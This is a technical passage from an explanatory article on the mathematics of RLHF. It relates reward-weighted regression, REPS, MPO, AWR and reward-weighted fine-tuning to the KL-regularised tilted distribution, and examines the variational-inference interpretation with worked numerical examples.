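Later algorithms kept the exponential weights but derived them from a limit on how far the policy may move. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) addresses policy updates that discard too much information from earlier trials. A policy that switches to the best action seen so far stops exploring and often settles on a poor solution. The algorithm, REPS, maximises expected return while keeping the KL divergence of the new state-action distribution from the observed one, averaged over the new distribution, below a limit $\varepsilon$. The solution multiplies the old probability of an action by $e^{\delta/\eta}$ and normalises, where $\delta$ is the Bellman error, the reward plus the estimated value of the next state minus that of the current one. For a single response with no next state, $\delta$ is the reward minus a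 constant, so REPS produces a tilted distribution.

The user chooses the limit $\varepsilon$, and solving a second, convex optimisation problem gives the temperature $\eta$. In the four-response example, a limit of 0.531 nats gives $\eta = 1$ in the first round. REPS learned faster than policy-gradient methods on three small test problems, but even with the limit, it still depended on the starting policy. In simulated table tennis, where a network chose among ready-made strokes, training from a policy with a success rate of about 24% could get stuck at about 39%. Training from a better policy reached up to 59%.

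Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) separated the tilting from the fitting in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO). MPO first computes a target distribution proportional to $\pi_k\, e^{Q/\eta}$, where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $Q$ is the expected total reward after an action. As in REPS, a limit on the KL divergence determines $\eta$. They preferred a limit to a penalty because reward and divergence have no common scale, which makes a penalty coefficient hard to choose. MPO then fits a network to the target by weighted maximum likelihood, with a second KL limit between the old and new networks to reduce overfitting to the sampled actions.

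Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is simpler because it fixes the temperature $\beta$ in advance. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used the weight $e^{(\text{return} - V)/\beta}$, where the baseline $V$ is a learned estimate of the average return from that state. They found the baseline crucial. It would cancel in the normalisation for a single prompt, but a network learns from many prompts at once. With $\beta = 1$ and no baseline, a prompt whose rewards are all 5 points higher than another's would count about 148 times as much in the fit. They also capped the largest weights, because occasional extreme values made the gradients explode. The cap weakens the tilt, since all responses whose weights would exceed it get the same weight, however much their rewards differ.

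Standard reward-weighted regression discards its samples after each round. AWR keeps them in a buffer, so its KL limit is relative to a mixture of recent policies. Peng and colleagues also trained AWR on fixed datasets, where the mixture never changes, so its target stays the same tilted distribution however long it trains.

| Method | Weight on a sample | What the new policy stays close to | How the temperature is set |
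|---|---|---|---|
| Classical reward-weighted regression | Reward, or an increasing function of it | No explicit limit | No temperature, or refitted each round |
| REPS | exp(Bellman error / η) | Observed states and actions | From a KL limit |
| MPO | exp(Q / η) | Current policy | From a KL limit |
| AWR | exp((return − V) / β) | Mixture of policies in the buffer | Fixed in advance |
| RLHF's exact solution | exp(r / β) | Frozen reference model | Fixed in advance |

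Where repetition leads depends on what the policy is kept close to, shown in the third column. In MPO, and in REPS when each round uses fresh data, this is the policy from the previous round, so it changes as training continues. RLHF penalises distance from a fixed model.

### What repetition does

Suppose that each round samples from the newest policy, weights the samples by $e^{r/\beta}$ and fits them exactly. Starting from the reference model, each round multiplies the probabilities by the same factor again, so after $k$ rounds

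$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k r(y)/\beta}$$

The first round gives $\pi^*$. The second gives the optimum for a penalty coefficient of $\beta/2$, and the $k$th gives the optimum for $\beta/k$. The effective penalty shrinks toward zero as the rounds accumulate, even though $\beta$ itself stays fixed. The four-response example with $\beta = 1$ shows this.

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | J with beta = 1 |
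|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.763 | 1.232 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.546 | 0.891 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.858 | 2.843 | 0.471 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 2.980 | 0.106 |

Expected reward rises in every round, as the theory implies. But $J$ peaks after the first round and then falls, and by the third it is lower than for the untrained reference model, a decline that can't be seen from the reward alone.

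Limiting the KL divergence in each round doesn't change where repeated rounds lead. If the rounds use temperatures $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$, their tilts add up to $r\,(1/\eta_1 + 1/\eta_2 + \dots)$, even if each one is small. Tilt also accumulates this way when some developers replace the reference model with the newest policy during RLHF and optimise again.

Repeatedly weighting responses in proportion to reward also concentrates the policy on the highest-reward response. After $k$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, r^k$. In the example, D has a probability of 0.2 after one round, 0.70 after five and 0.95 after ten. Since $r^k = e^{k \log r}$, one round of classical reward-weighted regression is the exact solution of a KL-regularised problem with $\beta = 1$ and $\log r$ as the reward. A response with zero reward has $\log r = -\infty$, so its probability falls to zero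 after one round, as A's did.

Rewards of only 0 and 1 are an exception. The first round produces the reference distribution restricted to correct responses, and further exact rounds change nothing because every power of 1 is 1.

### Convergence to the greedy optimum

Before 2021, researchers knew that the method improves the policy under certain conditions, but not when it reaches the best one. Štrupl and colleagues proved that classical reward-weighted regression, with weights proportional to return, converges to a policy that maximises expected return. Their proof covers tasks with many steps, where the value of an action depends on what the policy does later, so it changes between rounds.

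The theorem assumes that rewards are strictly positive and that the sets of states and actions are compact, which includes finite sets and closed, bounded ranges of motor commands. Rewards and transition probabilities must vary continuously, and the starting policy must give every action positive probability. The theorem also assumes exact values and a policy that can be any distribution, so it does not cover neural networks or estimates from samples. With function approximation, Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best. In their experiment, which met the assumptions, an agent had to cross four rooms on a grid. Its return, averaged over 100 runs from random starting policies, rose smoothly to the optimum.

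For finite sets of states and actions, convergence is R-linear, meaning that the error after $n$ rounds is at most a constant times $\alpha^n$, for some $\alpha$ below one. Štrupl and colleagues illustrate the rate with two actions that return 2 and 1. Each round doubles the odds of the better action. Starting from equal odds, its probability is 0.67 after one round, 0.80 after two and above 0.999 after ten. With continuous actions, convergence can be much slower. When the action is a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and the return is $a + 1$, the gap between the expected return and its maximum of 2 shrinks only like $2/n$, and is still about 0.02 after 100 rounds.

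This result is desirable in robot control, where the reward expresses the task and one good command per situation is enough. In RLHF, the same limit is the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues described. Even a perfect run of classical reward-weighted regression therefore solves the KL-regularised problem only in the limit where $\beta$ goes to zero.

### Repeating without losing the reference

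Repetition can still lead to $\pi^*$ if the total tilt is controlled. The simplest way is to divide the tilt among a planned number of rounds. For example, if each of ten rounds uses the weight $e^{r/(10\beta)}$, the weights multiply to $e^{r/\beta}$ and give exactly $\pi^*$. Training has to stop there, because an eleventh round would overshoot.

Alternatively, the weights can correct for the policy that produced the samples. If the samples come from $\pi_k$, the weight

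$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_k(y)}\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

makes $\pi^*$ the target in every round, because $\pi_k$ cancels. The same weight results from putting RLHF's modified reward, $r - \beta \log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in the exponent. Sampling from the newest policy is thus compatible with a fixed reference, as long as the weights include the penalty.

The correction can make the weights very uneven. After two uncorrected rounds in the example, the policy produces A only 1.6% of the time, and a sample of A must count 20 times as much as a sample of D to bring the policy back to $\pi^*$. Peng and colleagues mention this problem in an earlier version of reward-weighted regression that reused old samples, where the correction increased the variance of the estimates.

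A third approach keeps both the penalty against the reference model and a penalty on the size of each step. Suppose that each round maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

The derivation of the tilted distribution carries over and gives

$$\pi_{k+1} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; \pi_k^{\,\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}\; e^{r/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

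Substituting $\pi^*$ for $\pi_k$ in the update returns $\pi^*$, so the tilted distribution is a fixed point for any value of $\lambda$. The step penalty $\lambda$ affects only how quickly the policy approaches it. If $\lambda = \beta$ and training starts from the reference model, the policy has half of the full tilt $r/\beta$ after one round, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three.

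## In what sense is RLHF variational inference?

The last stage of RLHF is variational inference in an exact mathematical sense. Maximising $J$ is the same as maximising the usual variational bound for a probabilistic model whose prior is the reference model and whose posterior is the tilted distribution. This interpretation is weaker as an account of learning from evidence, because developers choose the likelihood instead of deriving it from data, and the posterior is over responses and doesn't represent uncertainty about what people prefer. The interpretation also needs a correction when the language model acts in an environment with random outcomes.

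### Turning the reward into a likelihood

Bayesian inference updates a prior distribution over something unknown to a posterior distribution after an observation. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation given each possible value of the unknown.

In the model for RLHF, the unknown is the response $y$ to a given prompt, and its prior is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The observation is that a yes-or-no variable $O$, the optimality variable, equals 1. Its probability depends on the reward:

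$$p(O=1 \mid y) = e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

Subtracting the highest possible reward $r_{\max}$ keeps this probability at or below one. Korbak and colleagues instead assume that rewards are never positive, and they set $\beta = 1$. The choice of level has no effect on the posterior, which Bayes' rule gives as

$$p(y \mid O=1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}}{p(O=1)} = \pi^*(y)$$

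The four-response example with $\beta = 1$ works out as follows.

| Response | Prior | Reward | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.368 | 0.055 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.293 |

The products sum to $p(O=1) = 0.171$, the probability that $O = 1$ for a response drawn from the reference model. Statisticians call this the evidence. Rejection sampling also kept 17% of draws in this example, because it keeps each draw with a probability equal to its likelihood. The name "optimality" is a little misleading, because $O = 1$ only means that a response has passed a random filter that favours high rewards. A has the lowest reward and still passes about 5% of the time.

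### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference approximates a posterior by maximising a lower bound on the logarithm of the evidence. For any policy $\pi$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log p(O=1) = \log \sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p(O=1 \mid y)}{\pi(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p(O=1 \mid y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Inserting the likelihood turns it into

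$$\text{ELBO}(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - r_{\max}}{\beta} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{J(\pi) - r_{\max}}{\beta}$$

Since $r_{\max}$ and $\beta$ are constants, the policy that maximises the bound also maximises $J$. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. In the example, $\log 0.171$ is −1.768. The uniform policy has $J = 1.189$, so its bound is −1.811 and the gap is 0.043 nats, the same value found earlier with the objective-gap identity.

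The proof that reward-weighted regression never lowers expected reward used the same inequality. In Bayesian terms, the posterior from each round of reward-weighted regression becomes the prior for the next, while RLHF keeps the prior fixed.

### Control as inference

The optimality variable comes from a line of research called control as inference. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) is the standard presentation, and it credits the underlying idea to earlier work by Todorov, Ziebart, Kappen, Toussaint and others. Researchers hoped that treating the choice of actions as an inference problem would let them use the many existing approximate inference methods.

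Levine gives each step of a multi-step task its own optimality variable, with probability $e^{r}$ for that step's reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal weights each trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) by the exponential of its total reward. To obtain a policy, Levine works backwards from the end of the task, computing for each state the probability that all remaining steps will be optimal. The logarithm of this probability is a soft value function. For a language model with a reward at the end of the response, this logarithm equals $(F(s) - r_{\max})/\beta$, where $F$ is the soft value defined earlier.

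Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, and the resulting objective is expected reward plus the entropy of the policy. He notes that this loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior. The KL-regularised objective is an instance of this:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \beta H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. RLHF is thus entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out a practical difference. Most algorithms for entropy-regularised control aim at a target built from a learned value function, so the target moves whenever the value estimates change. RLHF's target stays fixed during training, which is why we can describe the whole stage as minimising a single KL divergence.

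### What the reading adds

Korbak and colleagues (2022) argue that the Bayesian reading explains why RLHF has a KL penalty, because the penalty follows from updating a prior. On the usual account, developers want high reward and add the penalty to prevent damage.

For any likelihood, the evidence lower bound (ELBO) equals the expected log-likelihood minus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, so neither the penalty nor the order of its arguments depends on the exponential form. The form of the likelihood affects only how the reward enters the bound. If the likelihood were proportional to the reward itself, the first term would be the expected logarithm of the reward, as in one round of classical reward-weighted regression. Using $e^{r/\beta}$ is a choice that Levine grants may look arbitrary at first, but he defends it by the natural posterior it produces.

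Korbak and colleagues put more weight on a second advantage, the separation of modelling from inference. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, and inference means producing samples that follow it, at least approximately. If a trained model behaves badly, the target may be wrong or the approximation may be poor, and the two faults need different remedies. A developer could also keep the target but replace training with rejection sampling or another technique that steers a frozen model while it generates text, just as statisticians can choose between variational methods and sampling ones.

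*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to steer agents built on proprietary models, whose parameters outsiders cannot train. The method runs 15 copies of an agent in parallel. At one or two chosen steps, a separate, smaller network estimates each copy's future reward, and the method resamples the copies, tending to drop those with low estimates and duplicate those with high ones. With an exact soft value function and infinitely many copies, the result would follow the tilted distribution.

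On a simulated shopping task, the method raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.403, for the best of 15 independent attempts, to 0.488. On a task of crafting items in a game, it lowered GPT-5.1's score from 0.889 to 0.790. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 already did so well there that the network sometimes discarded good attempts. These results show that the reading can lead to useful algorithms, but not that the samples follow the target, because each score is for the best of 15 attempts. The network also learns to predict ordinary expected reward, which can differ considerably from soft value.

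In practice, modelling and inference are less separate than in theory, because developers often retrain the reward model on responses from the latest policy. How well the policy approximates one target distribution therefore affects the next one.

### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning is not a good framework for fine-tuning language models. They support this with what they call a double dissociation argument, a term from neuropsychology for evidence that two abilities can fail independently. Reinforcement learning leads to degenerate text unless it also minimises a divergence, but minimising a divergence works well even without reinforcement learning. For example, generative distributional control minimises the KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order from RLHF and gets comparable results. They infer that RLHF succeeds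 because it minimises a divergence and not because it maximises reward.

The two descriptions of RLHF are equivalent, because the objective-gap identity implies that every gain in $J$ means a smaller divergence from $\pi^*$. No experiment on RLHF itself could therefore show that one description explains its success better than the other. The argument has to rely on related methods, which is difficult because they differ from RLHF in more than one respect.

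Reinforcement learning without a penalty ($\beta = 0$) causes the policy to collapse. A very small positive $\beta$ has nearly the same effect, even though training then minimises a divergence from a well-defined target. Whether the outputs stay varied depends on how broad that target is.

The prior matters as well. An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform prior. When Ziegler and colleagues used such a bonus and got gibberish, the run was also minimising a divergence from a target, but that target contained no information about natural language.

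Generative distributional control works without maximising expected reward, but it still needs a reward or some other statement of the desired behaviour. Without one, the target would be the reference model itself, and training would change nothing. Later practice also weakens the claim that reward maximisation needs the penalty, since *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* omitted it when training models on mathematics.

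The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Korbak and colleagues draw. For open-ended text with a learned reward, a good target combines information about preferences with an informative prior, and policy gradients are one of several ways to approach that target. Whether developers should want that posterior is a separate dispute.

### How Bayesian is the posterior?

Unlike in ordinary Bayesian inference, nobody observes the evidence $O$ in RLHF. Training always conditions on $O = 1$, and the likelihood is a function of the reward chosen by the developer rather than a description of how the world produces the evidence. Levine shows that deleting the optimality variables and multiplying the prior by $e^{r}$ gives identical results, and he describes the choice between the two formulations as a notational convenience.

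In some cases the likelihood has a literal meaning. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to a classifier's log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood is then the classifier's probability that the text is inoffensive. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

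The correspondence holds only when $\beta = 1$. Suppose two texts have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the evidence favours the first by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the reward by a small $\beta$ amounts to counting the same evidence several times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, as if ten independent judges had each found the text inoffensive.

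Preference data have a similar interpretation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}$ is the odds that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. With $\beta = 1$, tilting multiplies the reference model's odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ by these odds. A reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 7.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap multiplies them by about 500 million, although labellers would still choose the worse response 12% of the time.

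A statistician would estimate the strength of the evidence from data, but developers tune $\beta$ until the trained model behaves well. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

Korbak's 2024 thesis extends the Bayesian interpretation to every stage of a model's training. Each stage conditions on further evidence about human preferences, and its posterior becomes the prior for the next stage. This is sound if each stage brings new information. If two stages use the same reward, the second counts the same evidence again, as in repeated reward-weighted regression.

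The posterior is a distribution over responses, so it does not represent uncertainty about what people want. A Bayesian would represent that uncertainty with a distribution over reward functions, which RLHF normally replaces with a single fitted reward model. Suppose that response A certainly has reward 1, while the data leave B's reward equally likely to be 4 or −2. Both have an average reward of 1, so a reward model that outputs averages gives them the same tilt, and the uncertainty about B has no effect.

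Korbak says we will never be certain that we have the right reward function, and that this is a reason to stay close to human text, which carries much implicit information about preferences. He also suggests that it would be more principled to average the training signal over several world-views. The prior limits the damage from a wrong reward, but it does so equally whether a response's reward is well known or mostly guesswork.

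### What the missing uncertainty costs

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticises control as inference on similar grounds. It studies agents that learn about an unknown environment by acting in it. Such an agent should sometimes try an action with a low expected reward, because the result may improve its later decisions. The usual framework puts the expected reward into the exponential, which discards the agent's uncertainty.

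Their simplest example has $N$ actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2's reward is either always 2 or always −2, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. Each of the remaining actions gives a reward slightly below 1. If the task will repeat often enough, the best strategy is to try action 2 once and then choose whichever action is better. On average, this strategy loses 1.5 units of reward compared with an agent that knew action 2's reward from the start.

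Action 2 has an expected payoff of 0, so tilting by expected reward makes the agent unlikely to choose it. With 100 actions, a uniform prior, a temperature of 0.1 and a payoff of 0.999 for the remaining actions, the agent tries action 2 about once in 2.2 million attempts. Even with the best temperature, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of actions. Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis from the agent's actual posterior and acts as if it were true, loses 2 units on average, however many actions there are.

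O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a modest fix called K-learning, which averages the exponentiated value over the agent's uncertainty instead of exponentiating the average. In the example above, K-learning gives action 2 a probability of 99%, so the agent quickly learns which case it is in. In a larger test, the agent had to cross a grid and could reach the only reward by moving right at every step. K-learning and Thompson sampling worked on large grids, while an algorithm based on the usual framework did not.

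They concede that algorithms from the usual framework are easy to implement and can work extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty. One could also reply that the problem is the choice of target distribution. Korbak cites a 2021 analysis by Millidge and colleagues, who found that divergence minimisation leads to information-seeking when the target distribution includes the unknown quantities. RLHF's target includes only responses, so this result doesn't apply to it.

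How much of the criticism applies to RLHF depends on the part of the process. During the last stage, the reward model is fixed and can score any response, so the policy has no unknown rewards to discover, although its search may still miss good responses. Across repeated rounds of data collection, the criticism applies in full, because the responses labellers see determine what the next reward model can learn.

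K-learning's remedy would be risky in the last stage. In the example with the uncertain response B, averaging the exponentials gives B a probability of 0.91 under a uniform prior and $\beta = 1$. This optimism helps an agent that will soon observe the true payoff, but a language model trained against a fixed reward model would drift toward the responses whose rewards are least certain, and nothing in that stage would correct it.

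### When the environment is random

In the example with the coin-flipping tool, tilting the whole sequence also tilts the coin flips, which the policy doesn't choose. The same applies to search results or a user's replies. When an agent has options to choose between, tilting these events leads it to choose badly.

Suppose that an agent chooses between two options. A pays 1. B pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so its average payoff is 0.6. The prior is uniform and $\beta = 1$. Naive conditioning treats the choice and the outcome as one sequence and weights each sequence by its exponentiated reward:

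$$\text{A}: 0.5\, e^{1} \approx 1.36, \qquad \text{B wins}: 0.5 \times 0.2\, e^{3} \approx 2.01, \qquad \text{B loses}: 0.5 \times 0.8\, e^{0} = 0.40$$

After normalising, B has a probability of 0.64. Given that the agent chose B, the posterior probability of winning is 2.01/2.41, or 83%, although the real lottery pays out only 20% of the time. Conditioning on success has changed the odds of the lottery as well as the choice.

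| Method | Probability of B | Assumed chance that B wins | Actual expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.50 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| Naive conditioning | 0.64 | 83% | 0.74 | 0.705 |
| Environment held fixed | 0.40 | 20% | 0.84 | 0.820 |

Naive conditioning does worse than keeping the prior. The expected reward is 1.96 under the posterior, but 0.74 under the resulting policy. The error grows as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy from naive conditioning almost always chooses B, while the policy that maximises $J$ chooses it less than 2% of the time.

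Levine explains the mistake as assuming that the agent can change the probabilities of outcomes in the environment, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. An agent that could do this would reasonably remove the unlucky outcomes of a gamble. Real agents cannot, so the resulting policies take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

His repair restricts the approximation. Write $a$ for the agent's choice and $z$ for the outcome. Variational inference normally looks for the closest distribution in some convenient family. Here, the family contains only distributions of the form

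$$q(a, z) = \pi(a)\, p(z \mid a)$$

where $p(z \mid a)$ is the true behaviour of the environment and only $\pi$ can change. This is structured variational inference, so called because it imposes a structure on the approximating distribution. The environment's probabilities appear in both the approximation and the model, so they cancel in the lower bound. Up to a constant, what remains is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\bar r(a)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}), \qquad \bar r(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid a)}\big[r(a,z)\big]$$

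and its maximiser is $\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\, e^{\bar r(a)/\beta}$. The outcomes are now averaged before the exponential, and B has probability $e^{0.6}/(e^{1} + e^{0.6}) \approx 0.40$. For tasks with several steps, Levine applies the same correction to every random transition. The value of an action becomes its reward plus the ordinary average of the soft values that may follow, where naive conditioning would use the logarithm of their average exponential.

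With this repair, a distribution closer to the naive posterior is not necessarily better. Even the best distribution in the restricted family is 0.51 nats from that posterior. In most applications of variational inference, a statistician would want to close such a gap with a more flexible family, but here that family would include distributions that make lucky outcomes more likely than they really are.

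The same distinction separates K-learning from naive conditioning, although both average exponentials. If B's payoff were fixed but unknown, with a 20% chance of being 3, the agent could discover it by trying B once and use that knowledge in every later attempt. Optimism would then be a way of learning. If the payoff is instead drawn independently on each attempt, nothing the agent learns from one attempt improves its chances on the next.

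For the same reason, developers of tool-using agents have to specify which probabilities in a trajectory the reward may change. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's transitions as part of the policy, so in a random environment their target distribution also favours lucky outcomes. Selecting a lucky copy may be harmless in a simulator that can run many copies of an episode, but an agent that spends real money cannot discard the purchases that went badly.

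## Can RLHF be replaced by supervised fine-tuning with reward weights?

Supervised fine-tuning with reward weights can replace RLHF in principle. It is one round of reward-weighted regression, which reaches the tilted distribution if the responses come from the reference model, the weights are exponential in the reward and the fit is exact. Training then doesn't have to sample from the policy, which is the slow part of reinforcement learning. In practice, the training responses often come from another source, which changes the target distribution. When the tilt is strong, a handful of responses also carries almost all the weight.

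### From a divergence to a weighted loss

Maximising $J$ minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, an average over the policy's own samples. The weighted loss comes from exchanging the arguments, which gives the forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = -H(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\log \pi(y)\big]$$

The entropy $H(\pi^*)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising this divergence means maximising the average log-likelihood of responses drawn from $\pi^*$. We can't draw such responses. But importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another, and the weight is the ratio of the two probabilities. For samples from the reference model,

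$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\log \pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \log \pi(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \log \pi(y)\right]$$

The reference probability cancels, and the right-hand side is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a weight on each response. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the weights of A, B, C and D are 0.29, 0.79, 2.16 and 5.86. D makes up 5% of the samples but 29% of the total weight, which is its probability under $\pi^*$.

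Both divergences are zero only at $\pi^*$, so they have the same optimum if the policy can represent any distribution. If the network can't represent $\pi^*$, minimizing one divergence may give a different policy from minimizing the other.

Like the baseline in advantage-weighted regression, $Z$ does not change the best fit for a single prompt, but it stops prompts with generally high rewards from dominating the training of a shared network.

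Exponential weights are always positive, which keeps the loss bounded below. With a negative weight, the network could lower the loss without limit by pushing a response's log-probability towards minus infinity. The drawback of positive weights is that training never directly lowers the probability of a bad response, which falls only because the probability of other responses rises.

### Keeping only the good responses

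Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses the simplest weights, 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. Its target is the reference distribution restricted to correct answers, which is the limit of $\pi^*$ as $\beta$ approaches zero.

A learned reward has no natural cut-off between good and bad responses, so *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) ranks them. It samples $K$ responses to each prompt from the current model, fine-tunes on the one with the highest reward for each prompt, and repeats until the reward stops rising. Only the order of the rewards matters, so their scale has no effect. RAFT also needs less memory than PPO, because sampling, scoring and training can run one after another with a single model loaded at a time, while PPO usually needs four at once.

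One round of RAFT trains the model toward the best-of-$K$ distribution, which is close to but not exactly a tilted distribution. In the four-response example with $K = 4$, this distribution gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.06, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.19. Expected reward is 1.71 and $J$ is 1.15, against a maximum of 1.23. A second round picks the best of four from a model that already produces the best of four, so its target is best-of-16, and the third round's target is best-of-64. In the best-of-64 distribution, D has a probability of 0.96 and $J$ has fallen to 0.17.

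Dong and colleagues' optional KL penalty ranks responses by RLHF's modified reward, $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Under $\pi^*$ this quantity is the same for every response, so all responses tie and $\pi^*$ is a fixed point. But a ranking ignores the size of differences. If the optimum is an even split between two responses and the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.49, that response has a slightly higher modified reward, and an exact best-of-4 round raises its probability to 0.93. Exact rounds would keep overshooting, though small gradient steps reduce the effect.

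Results for filtered fine-tuning seem to vary between studies. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that it tends to trail reinforcement learning on text generation, especially reasoning, and notes that only the limited number of training rounds keeps the policy near its starting point. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that RAFT, trained only on responses with positive reward, was competitive with PPO and GRPO on reasoning tasks. It attributes GRPO's main advantage to dropping prompts for which every response was wrong, rather than to its reward normalisation.

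*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that RAFT-type methods are a special case of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 or 0. If the responses come from the current policy and training takes a single gradient step on them, filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE make the same update, which makes the later result less surprising. The two methods differ when training takes many steps on the same responses.

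### A lower bound that loosens

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe this separation with an inequality. For non-negative rewards, importance sampling writes the expected reward of a policy as an average over the reference model's samples. Since $x \ge 1 + \log x$ for any positive $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, r\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[r \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

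With rewards of 0 and 1, the only part of the right-hand side that depends on the policy is the log-likelihood of the successful responses, so supervised fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on expected reward. The two sides are equal when the policy is the reference model, and the bound loosens as the policy moves away from it.

Their example has two levers. The left one succeeds half the time and the right one always, and the reference policy pulls each equally often. Among the successes, right pulls outnumber left pulls two to one, so the fitted policy pulls right two thirds of the time and succeeds in 5/6 of its attempts. The bound rises from 0.75 at the reference policy to 0.79 at the fitted one. Always pulling right would succeed every time, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity because the data contain successful left pulls.

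Qin and Springenberg take this as a sign that fine-tuning on successes doesn't use the information in failures. One could also say that fine-tuning has exactly reached its own target, the reference policy conditioned on success, which differs from the policy with the highest reward. The gap also depends on whether the same response can sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. If each response is either always correct or always wrong, as when a program checks a mathematical answer, the conditioned policy already succeeds every time.

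Their remedy, importance-weighted fine-tuning, weights each kept response by $q/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $q$ is a delayed copy of the policy in training. The weights make old samples count as if $q$ had produced them, so the target becomes proportional to $q\,r$. This is repeated reward-weighted regression without new samples, and it ends with the same policy, which in the lever example always pulls right. Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that this policy has collapsed to one action, though the correct one, and that the weights can grow too large on larger problems. They clip or smooth the weights to prevent this growth.

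Qin and Springenberg tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, on 1,000 curated solutions to hard problems. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data, a difference of three of the 30 problems. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the scores were 94.8% and 94.4%. They had no access to the parameters of Gemini Flash, the model to which they attribute the solutions, so they used the starting model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead. The training weights in this experiment therefore differ from those in the derivation.

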